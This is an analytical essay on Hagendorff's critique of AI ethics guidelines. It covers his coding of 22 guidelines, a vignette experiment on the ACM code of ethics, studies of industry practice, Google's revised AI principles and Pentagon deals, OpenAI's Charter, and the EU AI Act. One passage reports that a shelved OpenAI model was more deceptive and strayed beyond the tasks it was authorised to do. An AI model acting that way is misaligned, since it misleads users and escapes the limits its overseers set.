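# Hagendorff's "The Ethics of AI Ethics" and whether AI ethics guidelines work

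## What the paper claimed, and what its comparison of 22 guidelines shows

An AI ethics guideline is a document that states principles or values for building and using artificial intelligence, usually without legal force. Companies, governments, professional bodies and research groups published dozens of them in the late 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey from ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 guidelines, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18.

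Many of these documents follow principlism, an approach that sets out a short list of general principles, such as fairness or privacy, for other people to apply to cases. The approach is modelled on medical ethics. When the AI HLEG, the expert group that wrote guidelines for the European Commission, published a draft in December 2018, it listed five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) and credited a textbook of biomedical ethics. It is much easier to agree with such a list than to know what an engineer should do differently because of it. The difference between what guidelines say and what developers and companies do is called the principles-to-practice gap.

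In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) asked whether AI ethics guidelines actually affect human decisions in AI and machine learning, and his short answer was "No, most often not." The paper is the best-known critique of such guidelines. Thilo Hagendorff wrote it as a researcher in a machine learning research cluster at the University of Tübingen, and he now leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart.

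That answer combines three complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that a developer reads the guideline and then decides as they would have anyway. An experiment can test this, and Hagendorff relies on one that used the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society. The second concerns companies. Guidelines rarely come with an enforcement mechanism, meaning a consequence for a breach, such as a fine, a veto or a lost membership. He grants that a company can lose reputation and a professional can lose a membership, but thinks both threats are weak. The third concerns legislation. He argues that industry guidelines discourage binding rules by giving lawmakers the impression that self-governance is enough.

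A guideline could fail in one of these ways and succeed in another. For example, one that no engineer reads might still provide terms for a statute. So it matters which complaint each piece of evidence supports. The comparison of documents that opens the paper doesn't directly support any of them, but it still deserves a careful reading because people cite its numbers and parts of it are wrong.

### How he picked and read the documents

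Hagendorff searched Google, Google Scholar, Web of Science, the ACM Digital Library, and the preprint archives arXiv and SSRN for "AI ethics", "AI principles", "AI guidelines", and the same three phrases with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. He followed every link in the first 25 results, skipped duplicates, and then searched the references of the documents he had found. He also checked his results against a crowdsourced inventory kept by the group AlgorithmWatch, which gave him three more documents.

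Hagendorff then excluded documents that were more than five years old or concerned only one country, papers on a single aspect of AI ethics, and guidelines about big data, algorithms or robots rather than AI. He kept one text each from the EU, the United States and China, as the three largest AI "superpowers", and one from the OECD because it is supranational. He also excluded corporate policies, except for a few documents from industry and engineering associations and the guidelines of Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM, which he kept because media coverage had made them well known.

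He then marked which of 22 issues each document covered. An issue counted if at least one paragraph dealt with it explicitly. Isolated mentions counted only if the document was so short that it consisted entirely of them.

This is a sensible way to get an overview, which Hagendorff calls only "semi-systematic", but percentages from the sample do not generalise. He admits that leaving out texts in other languages biases the selection towards the West and North. He also applies his rules inconsistently, since he excluded guidelines about algorithms but included the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*. Six of the 22 documents come from two organisations. Four are yearly reports by the AI Now Institute, a US research group on the social effects of AI, and two are versions of a long text by the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. He does not mention a second reader checking his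 coding.

The figures below come from the journal version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. The preprint (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 documents. The journal version added AI Now's 2019 report, which changed several of the totals, so any different figures elsewhere are probably from the preprint.

### What is common, what is rare, and why

Privacy and fairness appear in 18 of the 22 documents and accountability in 17. Transparency, safety and a combined category for the common good, sustainability and well-being appear in 16 each, and human oversight in 12. The least common topics are certification for AI products (4), protection of whistleblowers (3), cultural differences (2) and the "hidden" social and ecological costs of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data labelling (2). Both entries for hidden costs seem to belong to AI Now, because Hagendorff's preprint marked only AI Now's 2018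 report in that category and the count rose to two when he added the 2019 one.

Hagendorff argues that the issues found in the most guidelines appear so often because they are easy to express mathematically and engineers have, or could develop, technical fixes for them. Examples include methods for removing bias from a dataset or analysing data without exposing the people in it. He adds that almost all the guidelines suggest that technical solutions exist, but only two give any technical explanation, and those explanations are very sparse.

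The idea is plausible, but his own table supports it only loosely. Explainability, the effort to make a model's outputs understandable, is among the most technical topics in AI ethics, yet it appears in only 10 documents, fewer than human oversight or solidarity and inclusion (11), and far fewer than the common good. Accountability, which ranks near the top, is largely about who answers to whom. He also does not consider a rival explanation. Privacy and non-discrimination were already subjects of law when these texts came out, so a committee looking for uncontroversial principles would naturally start there. Counting topics cannot separate the two explanations or show whether the technical fixes came before the demand for them.

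In the most contested step of his comparison, Hagendorff suggests that AI ethics is a typical case of male-dominated justice ethics. The idea comes from the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in 1982 that men typically approach moral problems through an ethics of justice, based on reason and rules, while women tend towards an ethics of care, based on relationships and needs. Psychologists have disputed the size of that difference ever since. Women make up 41.7% of the guidelines' listed authors, but only 31.3% without the four AI Now reports, which come from an organisation deliberately led by women. The share is lowest, at 7.7%, for the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which came from a community focused on technical solutions. Hagendorff says the AI Now reports come closest to an ethics of care, because they treat AI systems as part of a network of social and ecological dependencies.

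The arithmetic is right (55 women and 77 men, or 30 and 66 without AI Now). The inference is weak, for several reasons:

- Only 11 of the 22 documents have author counts in the table, so half the sample is silent on the question.
- The contrast rests on one organisation. AI Now exists to study the social implications of AI, and that alone would explain why its reports dwell on social implications, whoever wrote them.
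- In the preprint's table, all three AI Now reports then in the sample have a mark for fairness, which is one of the issues he treats as a sign of the "male way" of thinking.
- He writes that almost no guideline talks about AI in contexts of care, help or welfare. But 16 of the 22 cover the common good, sustainability or well-being, and the two IEEE documents have human well-being in their subtitle.

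None of this weakens Hagendorff's observation that most guidelines treat AI systems as isolated objects for experts to optimise. He could have made that point more strongly without citing Gilligan.

### Industry and science: a worked example

Hagendorff reports that guidelines from industry name 9.1 distinct issues on average and those from science 10.8. This comparison deserves a check before it is taken to show that companies write slightly less thorough ethics guidelines than academics do.

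The table classes eight documents as industry guidelines, with 14, 18, 9, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 8 issues, an average of 9.1. The 14 and the 18 belong to the two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the 2019 edition runs to more than 100,000 words. Committees with over a hundred members from universities, government and companies produced the 2016 version, so "industry" is a poor label for these documents. Without them, the industry average falls to about 6.8. Moving them to the science column would also raise that column's average from 10.8 to 11.7, widening the gap between the two from less than two issues to almost five.

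So the difference between corporate and academic guidelines is larger than he reported, which helps his case, but it may not mean much. A higher score means that a document mentions more issues, not that its ethics are more serious. Microsoft's list scores 6 with 75 words, because every keyword counts in so short a text. IBM's also scores 6, with 4,488 words. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed analysis of how people could abuse the technology, scores 8 with 34,017 words.

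### The omissions, and one that is not there

Hagendorff considers the gaps in the guidelines as important as the overlaps. He says that hardly any guideline discusses political abuse of AI through fake news, deepfakes or election fraud, and that few mention the lack of diversity among the people who build AI. None raises industry funding of university research, though companies pay for a large part of it. He warns that some gaps result from his own selection, since he excluded guidelines on robots and could hardly expect to find robot ethics in the rest. He also doesn't think all the omissions are equally bad.

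He also says that the guidelines do not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and that all of them omit machine consciousness. The table has no row for either topic, so both claims rest on his reading of the texts. Both are false, as a reader can confirm by checking the documents for a few minutes.

The clearest case is the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, which is entirely about AGI. In it, the company promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all. It also promises that if a safety-conscious rival project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The last five of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under the heading "Longer-term Issues". One is to plan against "catastrophic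 or existential risks", and another is to place strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves.

The IEEE's 2016 text also has a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, which recommends review boards for ambitious projects and systems that do not resist when their operators shut them down. The *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), call for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The mention is brief, but the whole 766-word text consists of brief mentions, so it counts under Hagendorff's own rule. The AI HLEG draft, the version he cites, has a subsection on longer-term concerns that covers both AGI and artificial consciousness. A footnote warns that conscious machines could suffer on a large scale. The group's members could not agree on the subsection and asked the public for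 views.

An AGI row in the table would therefore have had at least five marks, more than certification or whistleblowers got. Perhaps he meant only the danger of a "malevolent" AGI, which he mentions in his conclusion, since most of these texts discuss accidents, races and loss of control instead. Even so, his flat statement that the topic is absent is wrong. He is more accurate about other omissions on his list. The AI HLEG draft, for instance, mentions computing power and minerals from mines that mistreat workers, but only in a footnote, which would not pass his test of at least a paragraph.

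In the preprint, Hagendorff called the absence of AGI and existential threats "the most striking aspect" of the guidelines' omissions, but in the journal version he counted it among the justifiable ones because the technology is "purely speculative". In both versions he reports the view that "real" experts find the idea of strong AI rather absurd, and that the fear is more common among people without technical experience, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. But in the journal version he also concedes that a significant part of the AI community thinks AGI likely, and suggests that guidelines could discuss bans on some lines of research.

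This judgement has aged worse than any other in the paper. AI systems have become far more general than anything in use in 2019, and the topic has moved from the fringe of AI ethics to its centre. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles according to BAAI, has since told the UN Security Council that there is a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute followed its 2017 principles with a statement in September 2025, since signed by more than 106,000 people, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. Hagendorff has also turned to the topic. He runs a group on AI safety, and his 2024 review, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, treats safety and alignment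 (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as main topics alongside fairness and privacy.

### Do larger counts agree?

On the commonest issues, mostly yes. Jobin and colleagues sorted their 84 documents into eleven principles and found five in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in every document. The two counts line up like this:

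| Issue | Hagendorff, 22 documents | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, justice | 18 (82%) | 68 (81%) |
| Accountability, responsibility | 17 (77%) | 60 (71%) |
| Safety, avoiding harm | 16 (73%) | 60 (71%) |
| Transparency | 16 (73%) | 73 (87%) |
| Privacy | 18 (82%) | 47 (56%) |
| Solidarity | 11 (50%) | 6 (7%) |

The apparent contradiction in the bottom row comes mostly from how the categories were drawn. Hagendorff grouped solidarity with inclusion, while Jobin and colleagues put inclusion under justice. Similarly, sustainability on its own appears in 14 of the 84 documents, whereas Hagendorff's combined category of sustainability, well-being and the common good appears in 16 of 22. The gap on privacy probably comes from selection, since he kept documents that aimed to cover AI ethics as a whole, while the larger set includes texts on radiology, courts and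 self-driving cars. Anyone quoting a percentage from this literature should first check what the category includes.

Jobin and colleagues also looked at what the documents mean by their principles, which a table of marks cannot show. In some, "transparency" means disclosing source code, while in others it means disclosing how a system uses data, what its limits are, or who has invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main sources of proposals for audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. This last finding supports Hagendorff's point about technical fixes better than anything in his own table does, though it suggests that the preference for them is more typical of companies than of AI ethics in general.

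A later review by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, cited in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers 200 guidelines, about nine times as many as Hagendorff read. In 2026, the standard account is still that guidelines converge on a few principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works with four principles that have survived into legislation (fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy) and notes that the earlier documents never converged on how to put any of them into practice. None of the sources it discusses, including the OECD's principles, specifies a criterion for what counts as fair.

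Comparing more documents gives a firmer picture of what guidelines cover, but it doesn't show whether they change behaviour, which is the question Hagendorff started from. A guideline could have a mark in all 22 rows and change no one's behaviour. OpenAI's Charter has the lowest score in the table, yet it contains a more specific promise than most of the long guidelines. Hagendorff openly says that he takes up the question of implementation "from a theoretical perspective", and he had to rely on someone else's experiment for evidence of what developers do after reading a code of ethics.

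## Experiments and interviews: do codes change what developers do?

Hagendorff bases his claim about individual decisions on a vignette study, in which people read short invented situations and say what they would do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 vignettes to 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States. The students earned extra credit for taking part. A survey company recruited the professionals, who had at least five years' experience and were mostly over 40.

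Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text in another tab. The group shown the code had 49 professionals and 29 students, and the other group had 56 professionals and 34 students.

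Participants then chose between two actions in each vignette or said they were unsure. Many of the dilemmas came from questions about topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, which programmers had posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. One vignette resembled the dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection.

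### The result

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers to a vignette and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. If the code had no effect, running 11 such tests at the usual 5% level would still give a roughly 40% chance of at least one false positive. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11 (about 0.0045), the next smallest with twice that, and so on up to 0.05.

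None of the vignettes showed a significant difference, among either students or professionals. The researchers had also tracked whether the students opened the page with the code, and leaving out the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

The table gives the responses to three of the vignettes as examples. Each cell lists the number of people who chose option A, were unsure, and chose option B, in that order.

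| Vignette | Professionals with code | Professionals without | Students with code | Students without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5 / 3 / 41 | 6 / 3 / 47 | 0 / 2 / 27 | 1 / 1 / 32 |
| Volkswagen | 21 / 1 / 27 | 21 / 3 / 32 | 5 / 1 / 23 | 7 / 3 / 24 |
| Intellectual property | 35 / 5 / 9 | 28 / 8 / 20 | 13 / 6 / 10 | 16 / 10 / 8 |

In the Waymo vignette, option A was to download the source code to a personal drive and work at home, and option B was to stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose B whether or not they were shown the code of ethics, so there was little room for it to improve their answers.

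The Volkswagen vignette is more worrying, because 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) said they would write software to cheat a test. The share was 43% among those who had the code of ethics and 38% among those who did not. These figures count the professionals who chose option A, which must be writing the software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal chose to write it, and only 16 students avoided option B, so writing it cannot be option B.

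The intellectual property vignette has the largest gap among the professionals, of whom 71% chose option A with the code and 50% without it. The difference is significant on its own (p is about 0.02, recalculated from the published counts), but one such result is about what chance would produce in 22 comparisons, and the students show no such gap. McNamara and colleagues were right not to treat it as evidence that the code had an effect.

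### What the experiment could have missed

A null result is weak evidence of no effect unless the study was large enough to detect one. The figures in the next paragraph are approximate calculations made for this report.

Suppose half the professionals would choose a particular action without the code. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the code would have to raise that share to about 76%, or to about 83% in the smaller student groups. With the correction for 11 tests, the shares would have to reach roughly 83% and 90% if the code changed only one answer. Most companies would welcome an improvement from 50% to 60%, but among the professionals it would be statistically significant less than one time in five, even before the correction.

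So the experiment is decent evidence that the code doesn't have a large effect on any of these decisions, but poor evidence about modest effects. A combined score across all 11 vignettes might have detected a small but consistent improvement, but McNamara and colleagues report only the separate tests.

Both groups had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. A company that never mentions ethics might still gain from either. The answers are stated intentions, which the researchers settled for because people in their pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas. The ACM code also covers computing in general, and no participant read a guideline specific to AI.

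The test favored the code in one respect, because participants saw it minutes before they answered and had no deadline or manager to please. A working engineer may have last seen a code of ethics at university. If a code has no visible effect under the test's conditions, there is little reason to expect a large one in an office. This inference is the best argument for Hagendorff's reading, but the experiment itself did not show it.

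Hagendorff states the finding more strongly than the researchers who ran the study. He writes that codes and guidelines have an effectiveness of "almost zero" and do not change the conduct of people in the tech industry, and in his conclusion he calls the single study "empirical experiments". McNamara and colleagues write that they "found no evidence" of an influence and that more participants might yield significant results. Their university also overstated the result in a press release headlined *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, though the release quotes Murphy-Hill as saying only that they "were unable to find any effect". Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and says that developers did not alter their "established ways of working". The study could not have shown this, because it used a questionnaire about a fictional company.

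### The students who remembered Volkswagen

McNamara and colleagues did find one significant difference, which was associated with recognising a news story rather than with the code. After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories, and 19 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 had chosen to write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students had (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that infamous cases might influence developers where codes do not.

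The evidence for this idea is thin. The study did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal, and those who knew about it may already have cared more about ethics. Students also named the scandal after answering, when anyone who had just agreed to write cheat software had a reason not to mention it. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a short review of the paper, calls the sample very small. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' responses can't settle the question.

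### Codes in other fields

Earlier research on simulated decisions, mostly outside computing, is more favorable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions with a code and two that found no significant effect. They copied the design and four vignettes of one of those two, a 1998 study by Cleek and Leonard. McNamara and colleagues' null result is therefore not fully independent of the earlier one, since the shared design may be bad at detecting what codes do. The six-to-two majority isn't strong evidence for codes either, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish.

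*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a better guide because it is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found no detectable effect of merely having a code of conduct, but fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one. Hagendorff cites it only in passing, as evidence that character and workplace also matter. It supports him better than the experiment does, because his main complaint about AI ethics guidelines is that they lack an enforcement mechanism.

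*Good apples in good barrels*, a later article on code enforcement, notes that the conclusion about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation that also pooled earlier studies, did find a significant benefit from codes themselves, as well as from support such as enforcement. Researchers therefore disagree more about what a code achieves on its own than about enforcement.

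Kish-Gephart and colleagues were also surprised to find that several of the factors they examined predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted intentions. If the same is true of codes, questionnaires about intentions could understate how much codes affect behaviour.

Experiments on what AI developers actually build are rare. In one, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of AI ethics and technical knowledge of it, then checked 8.2 million predictions for bias. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The results suggest that a company worried about bias should spend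 money on better data first. Testing the algorithms engineers write measures their conduct much better than a vignette does, but the experiment did not test a published code.

### What developers say about their work

Interviews can cover what a questionnaire about a fictional company leaves out, such as deadlines and managers. In the best-known early example, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, ranging from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not do so.

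That "no" partly reflects the word "ethics". One respondent avoided the word because everyone understands it differently. When the interviewers asked about practical matters instead, all five companies were concerned that developers should be able to understand how their systems work, and three had taken clear action on it. So companies were already doing some of what would count as transparency in a guideline, without calling it that.

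Vakkuri and colleagues also conclude that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. But their evidence for greater awareness suggests the opposite. The respondent who worked on medical AI said that strict rules made his team think about ethics "even less", because the requirements already settled what to do. That may be fine for patients if the rules are good.

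There is now much more evidence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which publishes AI principles and tools of the kind they assess, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

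In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some thought their work raised no such issues. Studies report that since 2023, developers have been more likely to know about these issues, and companies more likely to have specialist staff, routine fairness tests and internal rules. Vaast's study is especially useful because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

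In several studies, Australian practitioners attributed their awareness of AI ethics to their government's AI ethics principles. In a 2023 study, product teams said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a practical manual for designers, had drawn their attention to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Hagendorff says guidelines mostly lack this kind of influence. But these are self-reports, and interviews can't separate the effect of a guideline from that of new laws, bad headlines or a new colleague whose job is to ask about fairness.

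The obstacles have been more persistent. More than 100 of the 161 papers found that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to development work, and more than 120 found that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations still struggled to apply large technology companies' guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. The paper counts measure how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. About 80% of the papers include participants from the United States, and only nine include any from Asia. Still, the same complaints recur across six years and very different employers.

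Smaller studies from 2025 had similar findings. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, which tried out an ethics tool for people working on autonomous driving, found that practitioners considered AI ethics important but left it out of their work. Vakkuri and colleagues heard almost the same thing six years earlier. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* concludes that companies do too little to apply ethical guidelines in their day-to-day operations, and calls for guidelines built around concrete scenarios.

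The interviews match the research on codes most closely on the importance of consequences. Practitioners told researchers that legal risk was one of the most effective arguments for getting management to pay for responsible AI work. Some teams now document their models more diligently because the documentation counts towards their performance targets. Kish-Gephart and colleagues similarly found that enforcing a code matters more than having one. But consequences can also lead to box-ticking, and practitioners in several studies feared that documentation and fairness checks were becoming a formality.

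### Ethics instructions for coding agents

Developers now also write ethical instructions for the AI agents that write their code. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 files that developers use to direct such agents, from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gao used a language model to classify the text and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. These statements mostly concern accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability.

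These numbers are higher than a reader of Hagendorff might expect, but they need careful interpretation. Accountability and reliability are also ordinary engineering concerns, and the statements mainly protect developers, maintainers and other contributors, whereas public guidelines aim to protect users and society. No one has tested whether the agents follow these statements. This would be far easier to test than the effect of the ACM code, because a researcher could give an agent the same task a thousand times with the instruction and a thousand times without it, then compare the code it writes.

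## What companies and lawmakers did, and the dispute over what principles are for

Besides the lack of enforcement at companies, Hagendorff writes that when institutions take up ethics, it serves mainly as marketing. He adds that engineers have little training in ethics and no standing to raise objections, and that speed matters so much that ignoring ethics is easiest.

To explain this, he draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw modern society as a set of separate systems, such as business, science and law, each with its own test for making decisions. The test is roughly whether something is profitable in business, true in science, or legal in law. So an appeal to fairness changes what a company does only once it leads to something the company already counts, such as lost customers or staff who quit.

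Hagendorff warns against applying this theory to every case. His main exception is Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after Google employees protested. But he qualifies the exception, because Google may have been protecting its reputation, which is also an economic motive. This makes the theory hard to test, since business logic can explain why a company ignores its principles and also why it keeps them even at a financial cost. The theory does suggest that companies keep their principles for about as long as doing so costs them little, which is easier to compare with what companies have done.

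Hagendorff checks compliance only briefly. He says the goals of diversity, whistleblower protection and human autonomy are being massively missed, and notes that about 80% of professors at leading universities are men. Principles published in 2018 could not have changed that share by 2019. He admits that progress on safety and human oversight is difficult to assess.

### Google's promises, 2018 to 2026

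Google's AI principles are in Hagendorff's sample. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, the company published them days after confirming that it would not renew the Maven contract, so they did not cause the withdrawal. Nolan (2026) recounts that Google's leadership resisted at first and gave way as the staff revolt grew. Maven is therefore evidence for the power of staff, and the principles were partly a result of their pressure.

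In those principles, Google called its seven objectives "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Google then sought outside advice. On 26 March 2019, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight experts who would meet four times that year to consider hard cases under the principles. Six days later, MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others had signed a letter against the council's make-up. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council on 4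 April, nine days after announcing it. Munn points out that the council would have had no power to veto a project.

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles. Here are the four exclusions from 2018 beside the closest wording in Google's *Our AI Principles*, the revised text:

| What Google said in 2018 it would not pursue | Closest wording in the revised principles |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm | Developing AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
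| Weapons, and other technology mainly meant to injure people | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None |
| AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It did not mention that the pledges on weapons and surveillance were gone, though reporters noticed the same day. While Google dropped these pledges about how its AI would be used, the same post introduced a stricter version of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedures for testing its most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

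Google soon faced a case much like Maven under its revised principles. On 27 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had asked the chief executive to keep its AI out of classified military work. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", but that phrase comes from one unnamed person, whose account The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* repeats second-hand. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That is weaker than the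 2018 pledge, which made no exception for weapons under human oversight.

The 2018 text probably would not have stopped the Pentagon deal by itself. It covered weapons and technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause injury, and Google could have argued that general access to its models was neither. Google also took on Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, while the pledges were in force. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, says that Nimbus serves Israel's military and weapons makers. Still, under the 2018 text, Google would have had to explain publicly why the Pentagon deal was consistent with it.

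Some employees treated the principles as a promise and left. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal internally and proposed written limits for government contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". This is hard to accept unless Hassabis meant that they hadn't changed since 2025. Sofia Liguori, the engineer in Biddle's article, resigned in October.

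The two protests had opposite results, but more than the principles had changed between them. Google had far more at stake in AI by 2026, and the US government had just blacklisted Anthropic, a rival AI company, for refusing to drop restrictions from its own Pentagon contract. The sequence fits the idea that companies keep principles while they have little to lose by doing so, but we can't separate that cause from the others using one company's history.

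### The OpenAI Charter and a shelved model

OpenAI, by contrast, tried to give its Charter legal weight. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it said that investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter ahead of their financial returns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated mission with profit. Delaware's attorney general, who could have challenged the change, obtained a stricter term requiring the directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

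That gives the mission an outside enforcer, but it doesn't cover the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are close enough and careful enough. It still competes with Anthropic and Google, and it would be hard to show that this breaks the promise.

The best evidence against Hagendorff's pessimism comes from decisions in which a company gave something up. One is Anthropic's refusal, which upheld its written limits and lost it government business. Another is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal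 reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Unlike a list of values, a standard like this specifies a decision and what would block it. A company can claim to respect fairness after almost any product launch, but it would have a much harder time convincing the staff who ran a test that a failed model had passed. The standard also applies before release, when stopping is still fairly easy.

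But a company can abandon even a precise standard. Google's pledge on weapons also concerned a decision, and Google deleted it. OpenAI could likewise weaken its standard before the next model. It also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, since few customers want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a release, but not that it would keep doing so if safety and revenue conflicted for years.

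Law can make such a standard harder to abandon. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The companies still write much of the framework themselves, but the law allows fines if they don't follow it.

### Did guidelines hold off the law?

To support his claim that industry guidelines discourage legislation, Hagendorff cites a 2017 paper by the law professor Ryan Calo. That paper came out before Google, OpenAI and IBM had published the lists in Hagendorff's sample, so Calo could not have observed their effect on legislation. Among later critics, Munn cites Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official who called the focus on ethics a genius move by corporations, and the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who described "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. These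 claims are about what companies wanted and do not establish whether they got it.

The European Union is the best-documented case, and there a guideline fed into a law. The AI HLEG published its final guidelines in April 2019, with seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
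- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act. It said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from these guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The final Act, in force since August 2024, cites the guidelines in its preamble. Its articles on high-risk systems cover data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness, but environmental sustainability appears mainly among the aims of voluntary codes.

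The Act also went further than the guidelines by banning the scoring of citizens. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, had included this among the "red lines" he worked on, which were uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He denounced the final guidelines, which listed "critical concerns" instead, as lukewarm and deliberately vague. Autonomous weapons were another of his red lines, but the Act does not cover military uses.

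As of December 2026, these duties apply:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned practices such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.
- Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.
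- Since August 2026, chatbots have had to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious.

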